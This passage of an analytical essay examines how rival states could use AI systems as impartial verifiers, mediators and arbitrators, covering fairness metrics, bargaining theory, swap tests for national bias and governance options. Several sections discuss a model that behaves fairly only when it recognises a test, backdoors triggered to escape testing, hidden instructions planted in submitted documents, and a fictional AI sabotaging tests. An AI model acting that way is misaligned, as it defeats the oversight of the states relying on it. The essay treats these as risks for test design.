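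To make alarms about B as reliable as alarms about A, while still catching 45 violations, the verifier would have to cut its false alarms in B from 38 to 8, a false-alarm rate of about 0.8 per cent. A would then have grounds to complain, because its innocent facilities would be almost five times as likely as B's to be falsely accused.

No redesign can remove this conflict, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows with a short formula. Let *p* be the share of facilities in violation, *m* the miss rate and *r* the share of alarms that are correct. The verifier catches *p*(1 − *m*) of all facilities, and it raises (1 − *r*)/*r* false alarms for each one it catches. Dividing by the share of innocent facilities, 1 − *p*, gives the false-alarm rate:

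*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)/*r* × (1 − *m*)

If *m* and *r* are the same for both states but *p* differs, *f* must differ too. The only useful exception is a verifier that never raises a false alarm. If the states also want its clearances to be equally reliable, it must never miss a violation either.

The formula came out of a dispute about COMPAS, software that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for systems that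 give probabilities instead of alarms, and showed that it holds approximately when the standards are only roughly met. The result also applies to human judges.

A verifier could equalise its error rates by requiring stronger evidence against one state. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups whose base rates, the equivalent of violation rates, are 50 and 30 per cent. If the system flags anyone with a risk of at least 50 per cent, its false-alarm rate is 26.7 per cent for the first group and 9.3 per cent for the second. Lowering the threshold for the second group to 30 per cent makes the rates almost equal. Between states, this would mean accusing one on evidence too weak to accuse the other, which breaks symmetry.

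States could also manipulate the rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false-alarm rate falls if the number of innocent people in it grows while the number of false alarms stays the same. If A declared another 800 obviously harmless facilities, such as empty warehouses, its false-alarm rate would drop from 4 to 2 per cent, even though just as many innocent sites would be flagged. The agreement would therefore have to define which facilities count towards the rate.

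The verifier could ease the conflict by reporting a probability and letting governments decide when to act. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) shows that such scores can be equally reliable for two groups, so that 30 per cent of the cases scored at "30 per cent" are real in both, and equally good at ranking true cases above false ones. But checking the percentages requires knowing how many of the suspected violations were real. Although courts eventually find out which defendants were arrested again, a well-hidden violation may never be discovered.

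### Fair division

A mediator proposing a settlement has no correct answer to get wrong, so error rates don't apply. It needs a rule for dividing what the two sides gain by agreeing. The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the value of a settlement to each side, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be what each would get if the talks failed. The rule chooses the settlement that maximises

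(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing territory worth 100. If neither would get anything without a deal, the rule gives each 50. If A could expect 40 from a war and B nothing, the rule gives A 70 and B 30. Each state gets what it could expect from a war plus half of the remaining 60. Both therefore gain 30 over war, and any other split would make the product of their gains smaller than 30 × 30.

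This result is symmetric, since B would get 70 if it had A's army, but many people would hesitate to call it fair. It also rewards arming, because raising A's fallback from 40 to 60 would raise A's share from 70 to 80. A mediator that ignored fallbacks and always proposed an equal split would be symmetric too, but a state that expected 60 from a war would reject 50.

Nash showed that only his rule satisfies four conditions:

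- No other settlement would be better for one side without being worse for the other.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
- The units in which each side measures its gains make no difference.
- Removing a settlement that the rule would not have chosen does not change the outcome.

The third condition is especially useful between rivals because the mediator never has to decide whose loss is worse. If A multiplied all its valuations by ten, every product would be ten times larger, so the same settlement would still have the highest product.

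The fourth condition is easier to dispute. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) started from a different set of conditions and derived a rule that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose two states share a river that supplies 100 units of water. A could use all of it, B could use at most 50, and neither gets any without a deal. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. Both rules are symmetric and waste no water, so the states cannot choose between them on mathematical grounds alone.

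### Independence

Independence means that neither state can direct the system on its own. Let *x* be the evidence and questions that the agreed procedure allows, and let *s* be anything else one state might use to influence the answer, such as a private instruction, a threat to cut funding or a trigger hidden in a file. The system is independent of that state if

answer(*x*, *s*) = answer(*x*, *s*′)

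for every *s* and *s*′ available to it. The states can still change the procedure together.

An independent system can still be unfair by accident. For example, a model trained mostly on English text might misread Chinese documents more often than English ones. A system can also be symmetric without being independent. If each state could secretly suppress one finding a year, the system would treat them identically but serve both badly. A verifier with a backdoor might have equal error rates for both states in every test and lose its independence only when someone triggered the backdoor.

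### When the states disagree about the facts

Nash's rule assumes that the value of each settlement is known. Rival states often predict different outcomes from the same settlement, and this changes what an efficient broker should do. A policy is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other policy would be better for one side without being worse for the other.

The economist John Harsanyi proved that, if both sides have the same beliefs, an efficient policy gives each side's interests a fixed weight and maximises the weighted total. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this fails when beliefs differ. In the paper's example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

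Splitting the cake gives each 20. But if the robot will give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this bet to an equal split, although neither cares about the colour. No robot with fixed weights can offer this bet, because the weights that make the robot share a red cake also make it share a green one.

In general, an efficient policy must use each side's own beliefs to estimate how much a decision would help that side. It must also multiply each side's starting weight by the probability which that side gave to what the system has since observed:

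new weight of side *j* ∝ *w*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ(observations)

Suppose a shared AI manages the river and starts by giving both states' interests equal weight. A thinks each year has an 80 per cent chance of being wet, and B thinks 40 per cent. After three wet years, each state's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to that outcome, which is 0.512 for A and 0.064 for B. A's interests now count eight times as much as B's and make up 89 per cent of the total weight. It is sensible to rely more on A's weather forecasts after this, but the system also gives more weight to what A wants.

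In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple version. A simulated agent moved across a grid on behalf of two principals, who wanted it to reach different goals. One believed every move would succeed, and the other believed a fifth of moves would fail. The agent set off towards the second principal's goal. After eight successful moves in a row, which the second principal would have thought only 17 per cent likely, it turned towards the first principal's goal.

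When they ran it in a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight immediately and permanently fell to zero. A government that overstated its certainty could lose all its influence in the same way.

### Would a state accept this in advance?

Each state would have a reason to sign, because each expects its own predictions to come true. Critch and Russell hope that such terms could make a jointly owned AI attractive enough that two nations would share it instead of racing to build their own. But they say the agreement would work only if both sides kept to it after the bets were settled. Desai and colleagues found that the losing principal's expected reward dropped sharply once the agent changed course, and warn that a party in that position might want to stop cooperating, which a state could do by leaving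 the agreement.

One of the theorem's main assumptions, that each side knows what the other believes and still disagrees, also fails between rival states. If A were eager to bet on wet years, B might reasonably suspect that A had better data. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this as an unsolved problem, along with the incentive to misreport beliefs or exaggerate a fallback. When the observations that settle the bet come from one state's own records, that state can also falsify them.

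For these reasons, even a government confident in its forecasts would be unwise to let a powerful shared AI's priorities shift without limit. It might accept a small bet written openly into a treaty. For example, inspections could halve after three years without a violation and double after a violation. A host that expected to comply and an inspector that expected it to cheat could both prefer this to a fixed number of visits. With limited stakes, each side would give up some of the gains it expected, but the loser would have less reason to leave.

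### Deals that even a perfect broker cannot secure

Because the states may misrepresent what they want, even a broker that is impartial by every standard above faces the limit proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983).

Suppose A holds an island that it values at 0.4, and B values it at 0.6. Each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A broker asks both for a price and, if B's offer is at least as high as A's demand, sells the island at the midpoint. A does best to demand two-thirds of its true value plus 1/4, which is about 0.52. B does best to offer two-thirds of its true value plus 1/12, which is about 0.48. The sale fails, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have left both better off.

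The broker could charge B only what A says the island is worth and pay A what B says it is worth, so that neither could improve its price by lying. But B would pay 0.4 and A would receive 0.6, so someone else would have to supply the remaining 0.2. On average, completing every worthwhile sale requires an outside subsidy of at least 1/6, which is as much as the two sides together gain from those sales.

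A cleverer broker cannot avoid this limit. Whatever the bargaining rules, the parties would reach the same outcome if they told a broker the truth and it bluffed on their behalf, so any limit on brokers that are told the truth applies to every procedure. In this example, midpoint pricing is already as good as any procedure without a subsidy. A broker that maximised its own profit would complete a sale only if the values differed by at least 1/2, compared with 1/4 under midpoint pricing, and half of the possible gains would be lost. This is a reason not to pay a shared broker out of the deals it arranges.

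The theorem does not apply if both sides already know that a deal is worthwhile, or if each side's value can take only a few separate levels. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) finds that every worthwhile trade can go through if richer parties would pay more for the item and private information does not affect preferences too strongly. It also cites work showing that a third party who covers the shortfall can make efficient trade possible when the expected gains are large. A wealthy ally of both states might do this, but an AI has no money of its own.

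Two states could also commit to a broker before they know what they will want from each dispute. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe procedures from earlier work that complete every worthwhile deal without a subsidy, provided a party cannot withdraw once it learns that it should expect a loss. Few governments would give up the right to withdraw over something as important as territory. They might give it up for a long series of small disputes, such as those over fishing quotas, where gains in one year could offset losses in another.

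### Choosing a standard

A verifier needs independence most, because its other qualities matter little if one state can direct it. It should also be symmetric and have equal error rates for both states on test cases that both accept. If the states cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable alarms, equal error rates are probably the better choice. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a potential cheat considers the chance that monitoring will catch it, which depends on the miss rate. An innocent host worries about the false-alarm rate. The reliability of an alarm matters mainly to the government deciding how to respond, which can adjust for its own estimate of how often the rival cheats.

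Verification should not involve fair division. A verifier that finds three violations by state A and one by state B should not report two each to avoid conflict.

A mediator needs a rule for dividing gains and should apply it symmetrically. It doesn't need full independence if both states know about its bias and can refuse its proposals. States have used biased human mediators on these terms. An arbitrator needs as much independence as a verifier, because the losing side has agreed in advance to be bound by the ruling. If a broker also reports facts, such as whether a state has withdrawn its troops, those reports should meet the verifier's standards.

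The states have to make these choices themselves. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one definition over another. Each state will probably favour the standard that helps it. In the example of 1,000 facilities, B would prefer equally reliable alarms because far fewer of its innocent sites would face accusations. A would prefer equal error rates. A state with a strong army would prefer Nash's rule to an equal split.

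Rival states would find it easier to agree on a standard of impartiality before they knew which disputes would arise, though each already has a good idea of its own strength and of how often it intends to cheat. They cannot avoid the argument by asking the AI to choose a standard impartially, because it would already need a standard of impartiality to do so. If the states leave the question open, the developers will settle it when they decide which answers to reward in training.

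## Testing an AI broker for partiality

Suppose two states have agreed that a broker must treat them symmetrically and make mistakes about each equally often. Each will want to test a proposed AI against those standards before signing, and neither will accept a test that its rival designed alone. One useful test is to give the AI a case, swap the two states throughout, and check whether its answer switches sides too. The states can use this test without agreeing on the right answer to any dispute.

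### A test that both states could accept

In one version of a test case, a Chinese patrol ship has sunk an American survey vessel, and the broker must propose compensation. In the swapped version, an American patrol ship has sunk a Chinese survey vessel. The broker should propose the same amount in both.

The testers must also swap the captains' names, the ports and the newspapers quoted in the file, because any of these could identify a state. Some facts cannot be swapped believably. For example, a file that gives China the American fleet of aircraft carriers will contradict what the model learned in training. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, swapped the country labels on historical events and found that this sometimes strengthened a model's bias, and that sometimes the model detected the inconsistency. Small invented incidents are therefore better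 test cases than famous real ones.

Even a simple swap test needs care. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, wrote 79 short scenarios in which two countries clash, and asked models which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and order, and also asked which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours one country should change its answer when the question is reversed. This happened in at least 70 per cent of the combinations of model and language for only 31 of the scenarios. The main analysis left out the other 48 because they may have measured something else, such as a preference for whichever option came first.

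Rival states would probably want three more tests:

- Anonymised cases. Testers replace the states' names with "State 1" and "State 2". If the answer changes when the real names return, the names affected it. But removing a name may not hide an identity. When Bladon and Bent invented eight countries, a Chinese model, Qwen 2.5, rated "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest.
- The same dossier in both languages. Translators from each state should check both versions, because a clumsy translation can look like a biased model.
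- Secret cases. Each state writes its own cases and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of them before the developers finish the model. Nobody can then train the model on those cases, and neither state can alter them after seeing the results. International chemical weapons inspectors test laboratories in a similar way, with samples whose contents the laboratories don't know.

Some answers will change for no political reason, because language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Testers can measure this variation by repeating cases unchanged and by swapping two countries that neither state cares about.

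### How many cases it takes

Suppose a broker also reports facts, and it is wrong about state A in 10 per cent of cases and about state B in 12 per cent. If testers use unrelated cases for each state, the number they need per state is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The answer is about 3,800 cases for each state.

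Swapped pairs are much more efficient, because a hard case tends to cause an error in both versions. Suppose that in every 100 pairs the broker gets both versions wrong nine times, only A's version wrong once, and only B's version wrong three times. The error rates are still 10 and 12 per cent, but about 780 pairs are enough to detect the difference. About 31 of those pairs would contain a single error, perhaps 23 in B's version and 8 in A's. If a single error were equally likely to occur in either version, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 100 tests.

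An even split of errors would not prove the broker impartial. If 32 of the 780 pairs contained a single error, 16 in each direction, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true difference in error rates would still extend 1.4 percentage points either way. The states should therefore agree before the test on how much bias they would tolerate.

The states should also agree on which kinds of dispute to test separately. A broker that favoured state A in fishing disputes and state B in trade disputes could look balanced overall. But if the states test ten kinds of dispute, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting bias, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will.

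Testing more cases does not make up for a narrow selection. As with the AI auditor, finding no errors in 3,000 trials would be evidence only about cases like those tested, and would not rule out a trigger designed to escape testing.

### Do models favour their makers' countries?

Bladon and Bent tested two versions of models from seven developers: a base version trained only to predict text, and a chat version given further training, called post-training, in how to answer people. Most of the base versions were nearly neutral about China. Post-training moved six of the seven models towards favouring the developer's country or region. The chat version of Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba makes, favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

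Six out of seven is not very strong evidence, since coin tosses would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in eight. Taking the size of each shift into account lowers the probability of such a result by chance to about 3 per cent. Three of the four Chinese chat models also ended up near neutral or slightly against China. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers could not tell whether any developer had intended the shift.

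Telling models to be fair did not make them impartial. When Bladon and Bent instructed Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China fell from odds of about 22:1 to about 4:1. Salnikov and colleagues found that similar simple instructions had little effect.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, did not find the same link with the developer's country. It tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese, by asking them for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, and swapping the nationalities of the person asking and the person affected. Many individual models were biased when the two came from opposite sides of the US-China divide. On average, both the American and the Chinese models were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others. They showed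 no such bias when requests shifted no power, or when the two nationalities swapped were from neutral countries.

The two studies used different models and different tasks. Refusing to help someone differs from deciding who was right, so neither result can replace the other. The biases that Martorell and colleagues found were also small on average. Refusal rates on the two sides of the divide differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, too small a difference to detect with a few hundred unpaired cases.

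Together they suggest that a broker's country of origin does not reliably predict its bias. Neither China nor the United States could assume that a model built in its own country would be free of bias against it, so each would have to test the particular model on offer.

### When it is unclear which side a bias helps

A model can treat two states differently without clearly favouring either. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models more than 66,000 questions, generated from 400 foreign-policy scenarios with interchangeable countries. When asked to choose between using force and not using it, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The results were similar when the researchers counted only scenarios that all five countries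 shared.

An American official might see such a model as a loyal supporter or as an adviser who would drag the country into wars. Jensen and colleagues say their scenarios often have no objectively correct answer. They tested the models only in English and in late 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) later added DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, and placed it among those most inclined to escalate. A test of a broker would need to measure something that clearly favors one side, such as how much territory the broker asks each side to give up.

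Another approach compares a model's answers with what states have done. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, argue that a model should describe each country accurately instead of treating all countries as identical. In one test, they asked four models to vote as each permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 failed resolutions, then compared the answers with the real votes. Across this and four other tests, the models tended to portray China and Russia as more obstructive than they were in the reference record, and Britain, France and the United States as more supportive.

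In another test, the researchers chose resolutions that had passed, told the models that a veto had blocked them, and asked who had probably cast it. The models named Russia especially often. Choi and colleagues count this as bias because nobody had vetoed those resolutions. But Russia has used its veto more than any other member in recent decades, so a well-informed human might make the same guess. Knowing a state's record accurately would help a broker predict whether the state will accept a deal, but could prejudice a finding about whether the state committed a particular violation.

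### Language, filters and unrelated tasks

The language of a prompt can change a model's bias or even reverse it. Mistral, a French model, leaned against France when Bladon and Bent questioned it in English and towards France when they used French. The English result is less reliable because the model rarely chose either of the permitted answers. Martorell and colleagues tested eight languages and found that most of the differences between them cancelled out across models. Two states that used only one model could still be affected by those differences.

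A bias may also depend on the topic instead of the country. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that some Chinese models recited China's official positions when asked about human rights or ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi did this in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whichever country the question concerned. A swap test could miss this kind of bias. A broker that always sided with a government against a minority would treat A and B identically after a swap, but would help whichever state had more minorities it wanted to suppress. The secret cases should therefore cover subjects on which each state suspects the developers have views.

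The states must also test the complete system, since software around a model can change its answers. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests involving harmless claims, but only 18 per cent of those involving factual claims critical of China. Filtering by the company that hosted the model may explain some of the gap. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers on China differed consistently from those of other models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. The comparison models were mostly Western, so a different set might have changed the result.

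It also matters who runs the test. NIST, an American government agency, reported that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Beijing would ask who decided which narratives were misleading, and Chinese testers could write an equally pointed set of questions about Washington's narratives.

Bias might also show up in work that seems unrelated to politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, adding various descriptions of the customer. It ran each task five times, giving 250 answers per description. Serious security flaws appeared in 19 per cent of the answers when there was no description, and in 27.2 per cent when the customer ran an industrial control system in Tibet. The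 model also refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, 45 per cent of the time. CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, so the refusals came from its weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow official values may have accidentally taught it to respond badly to certain names. The results should also be read with caution, because telling 19 per cent from 27.2 per cent reliably takes about 410 answers per version, and comparing 120 descriptions with a baseline at the 5 per cent level would produce about six false findings by chance. Several of the significant results involved the same sensitive subjects, which is harder to attribute to chance. Another AI model graded the code, and agreed with a human on 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers.

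Two attempts to replicate CrowdStrike's result found no effect, which leaves the claim unconfirmed but not refuted. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, reports testing two of the sensitive descriptions and a neutral one on 20 tasks, five times each, without noticing a difference. With 100 answers per version, a test would have only about a 28 per cent chance of detecting the effect that CrowdStrike reported. A second attempt used 282 samples and a program that checks code for known flaws, and also found no difference. But commenters noted that about 85 per cent of the code had counted as insecure even without a sensitive description, far above CrowdStrike's 19 per cent, so the tasks or the grading must have been quite different.

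If the effect is real, a broker could announce balanced terms and still serve one state worse, for example by translating that state's documents carelessly or missing a loophole that hurts it. So testers should compare the quality of the broker's work for each side as well as its decisions.

### How AI has performed as a mediator and arbitrator

A broker that passed every test for bias might still be bad at settling disputes. The best-known experiment on AI mediation tested the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted a statement that the group might support, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants generally preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

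The participants in the Habermas Machine study were members of the public looking for common ground, with no military secrets to protect and little reason to lie, whereas rival governments would have both secrets and reasons to lie. When Casella and colleagues gave people a reason to bluff, mediation by a computer did not make peace more common. The Habermas Machine is therefore better evidence that an AI can draft a compromise than that it can get rivals to reveal what they would accept.

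Arbitration has moved further towards real use. American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a service for construction disputes between two parties who need no hearing. American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains the procedure:

1. Both parties agree to use the AI and submit their claims and evidence.
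2. They check that it has summarised their submissions accurately.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the record.
4. A trained human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award.

The service had not issued any awards by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so others could copy its procedure but had no awards from which to judge its fairness. The human reviewer also serves a legal purpose, because American courts might not enforce an award that no human had approved, according to an expert cited in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

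Two states could adopt the second step, since a party that has approved the AI's summary of its case cannot later complain that the AI misunderstood it. The fourth step, human review, would be harder to adopt. Companies in a construction dispute can accept a human arbitrator whom neither of them employs, but rival states would have to agree on a person whom both trusted to overrule the AI. If they could do that, they might ask that person to decide the dispute without the AI. Using the AI would still save time, and the reviewer would have to justify any change to a draft that both states had seen.

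### If the model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from a real dispute might be impartial only in tests. It could recognize a test file by its invented incidents, unusually tidy evidence, or a history in which two countries have swapped roles. This could happen without anyone planning to deceive, because if developers rewarded fair answers mainly on files that looked like tests, the model might learn to be fair only on those files.

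Suppose a model wrongly favours A in 20 per cent of real disputes but is fair whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises nine test files in ten, a set of 780 swapped pairs, or 1,560 files, would produce about 31 altered verdicts, all favouring A. The testers would detect the bias but underestimate it tenfold. If the model failed to recognise only one test file in a thousand, they would probably see nothing wrong.

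One reply is to make real disputes look like tests. The states could mix each real file with 20 decoys in the same format and run the broker on a machine with no outside connection. A model that behaved well whenever a file was likely to be a test would then have to behave well nearly all the time. The decoys would have to be as detailed and untidy as real files, and each state could use its own AI to write some of them.

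The states could also rerun real cases afterwards with the names swapped. If the broker had favoured A in the real dispute but answered fairly in the rerun because it recognised the test, the two answers would not match, which would help to expose the earlier bias. The states would have to keep the files under seal instead of erasing them. This method works best for frequent, minor disputes, because after a single grave crisis, one mismatch could be an accident, and the damage might be impossible to undo.

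### If a party rehearses its case

A broker can pass every swap test and still reward the state that is better at persuading it. Bladon and Bent found that rewording a question changed the strength of a model's preference by up to about 30 per cent, but not its direction. A state with a copy of the broker could try thousands of wordings in private and submit the most effective one.

Suppose an AI broker divides a disputed area between two states, and changing the wording of a submission typically moves A's share by 2 percentage points in either direction. If these effects follow a normal curve, A would gain about 6.5 points on average by using the best of 1,000 wordings, without making any false statements. Human mediators are also open to persuasion, but a government can't test wordings on an exact copy of a human mediator beforehand.

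A party could also hide instructions to the broker in its documents. NIST reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. A swap test would reveal this weakness only if the testers put such instructions in the files.

The states can make rehearsal less useful by keeping the original wording away from the broker. Separate software could turn each state's submission into a plain list of claims for that state to check, as parties do in the American Arbitration Association's procedure. The software could then reword the list in 25 randomly chosen ways, and the broker could average its answers. If the effects of the different wordings were independent, averaging would cut the typical effect of wording from 2 points to 0.4.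 Each state should also have a chance to answer the other's claims, because rewording can't restore facts that a state has left out.

A contest would show how much advantage remained. Each state's best team would get the same facts and a copy of the broker, then spend a week arguing for side A and another week arguing for side B. If the American team could move the result by six points for either side and the Chinese team by only one, China would have good reason to refuse the broker, even if the broker had passed every swap test. Giving both states the same AI to prepare their submissions would narrow the gap, but neither could be sure that its rival wasn't secretly using a better one.

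## Who would build, inspect and control the system

Suppose two states have agreed to declare every large AI training run. State A's satellites then detect more heat from one of state B's data centres than the centre's declared work should produce. A suspects an undeclared training run. B denies it and says its engineers were testing a new cooling system.

To settle this, someone has to open an inquiry, obtain B's records, have an AI analyse them and issue a finding. The states could each run their own AI on shared data, or build one AI together. They could rely on a neutral state or company, or on an international body. Or they could have several independent systems examine the same evidence and compare the results. B can try to forge or withhold its records under any of these arrangements, but the other dangers vary:

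| Arrangement | Opening the inquiry | Handling B's records | Analysing them | Issuing a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national AIs | A can start alone, and B can refuse to take part | A can leak whatever B gives it | Each state can rig only its own AI | Neither can veto the other's finding, so the two may conflict |
| One AI built jointly | B can veto it if both must agree | A hidden channel could send secrets to A | Either state may have planted a backdoor | Either can block it if release needs both |
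| Neutral state or company | The neutral party can stall under pressure | Its staff can leak | The supplier, or a hidden owner, can rig the AI | The neutral party can delay it |
| International body | Members can stall or outvote A | Officials can leak | A member that supplied the software can rig it | Members can delay it or vote it down |
| Several AIs compared | B can stall by disputing which systems take part | Each extra system is another possible leak | An owner can rig one, but a shared flaw affects all | One dissenting system can cause deadlock |

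### The case for separate national systems

A state has most reason to trust an AI it built itself. If each state uses its own, they don't have to agree on a model, share custody of its weights or search it for a rival's backdoor, which they might never find. Each can improve its system without asking permission, and if relations collapse they have no joint property to fight over.

States have cooperated like this before. From 1976 the Group of Scientific Experts, which included seismologists from both sides of the Cold War, worked out how countries could exchange seismic data to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. It ran large international trials years before negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty's organization, the CTBTO, now shares its monitoring data with governments, and each judges for itself whether a test has taken place. The Institute for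 Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computation, which would not depend on a rival's cooperation.

A state can detect earthquake waves from outside a country's borders, but not the contents of a data centre, so Harack thinks monitoring from outside is of limited use. State A's satellites can show that state B's computers were busy in March, but not what they were doing. B could let A's AI read the records on a sealed machine that released only a short answer, but B would then have to inspect that machine, which would make the arrangement much less simple.

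The usual objection to separate systems is that they leave disagreements unresolved. If A's AI concludes that B probably cheated and B's AI concludes the opposite, each government will cite its own, and other countries will have no reason to prefer either. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, American diplomats tell China that its leading AI is probably misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and offer to prove it if China hands over the AI's weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then supply tests for China to run itself. The Chinese AI passes, the Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests, and the talks stall.

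A shared AI would remove only part of this disagreement, because governments that accepted its assessment of the evidence could still have started with different levels of suspicion. Suppose it finds that the heat and the records are 20 times as likely if B ran a secret project as if it did not. A government that began with a 20 per cent suspicion would then be 83 per cent sure that B had cheated, while one that began at 2 per cent would be only 29 per cent sure.

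National AIs could also estimate how strongly the evidence favors one explanation over another. If A's system estimated that the evidence was 20 times as likely under one explanation as under the other, and B's estimated twice as likely, engineers could look for the cause of the gap. They might find that the systems assumed different amounts of heat from the cooling test, and then repeat the test with both sides present. This would work less well if the gap came from secret intelligence or from different readings of an ambiguous memo. A would then have trouble convincing its allies, even if its own AI was right.

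### Building one together

The boldest proposal for joint construction concerns AI in general rather than verification. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, suggest merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the merged laboratory, which would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would split the computing power for running these versions roughly equally.

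Goldstein and Salib point out that copying a model costs almost nothing, so a state that falls behind can catch up at once if the leader shares its model. But the leader could share a worse model and keep a better one secret. They think a joint laboratory would solve this as long as it remained the best in the world, because neither state could then have a better model of its own.

That condition is very demanding, since each government would have to put its best people and most of its money into the project and believe that the other had done the same. It also conflicts with current American thinking. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), for example, calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party in AI.

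A shared verifier would only have to be good enough for its task, so a joint project to build one could be far smaller than a project to build the world's best AI. However, a host with a much better AI might use that AI to forge records. The project would also need a plan for how each state would inspect the model and who would hold its weights, which Goldstein and Salib do not provide. Their plan for two national versions would not help much, because a backdoor in the base model could survive in both.

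*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that a state could place backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure, and that cooperation could reveal secrets or help a rival improve its own AI. It still concludes that research on verification may be one of the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals.

These two conclusions are compatible, because the danger depends on what the partners share. Two teams can write a specification for a tamper-evident seal together without running each other's code. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.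 A language model is much harder to share safely, because nobody can fully explain how one works.

The warning also does little to justify letting one side build the verifier alone, because a sole builder could plant a backdoor more easily than an engineer whose rivals are watching. Joint construction is still riskier than separate national systems, in which neither state runs the other's software. Harack suggests publishing the designs and paying large rewards to anyone outside who finds a serious flaw, which might attract more testers than either government could employ. This would work better for finding flaws in the machine and its code than for finding a backdoor in the weights, which outsiders might be unable to detect whatever the reward.

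The Open Skies Treaty offers another way to divide the work. It let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed type. The observed country could inspect the aircraft and its sensors before the flight, or insist on supplying its own aircraft. Two states could similarly agree on a specification for a verifier and let the host either inspect the other side's machine or supply one that meets the specification. If the host supplied the machine, the inspector would again have to authenticate equipment that the host had built.

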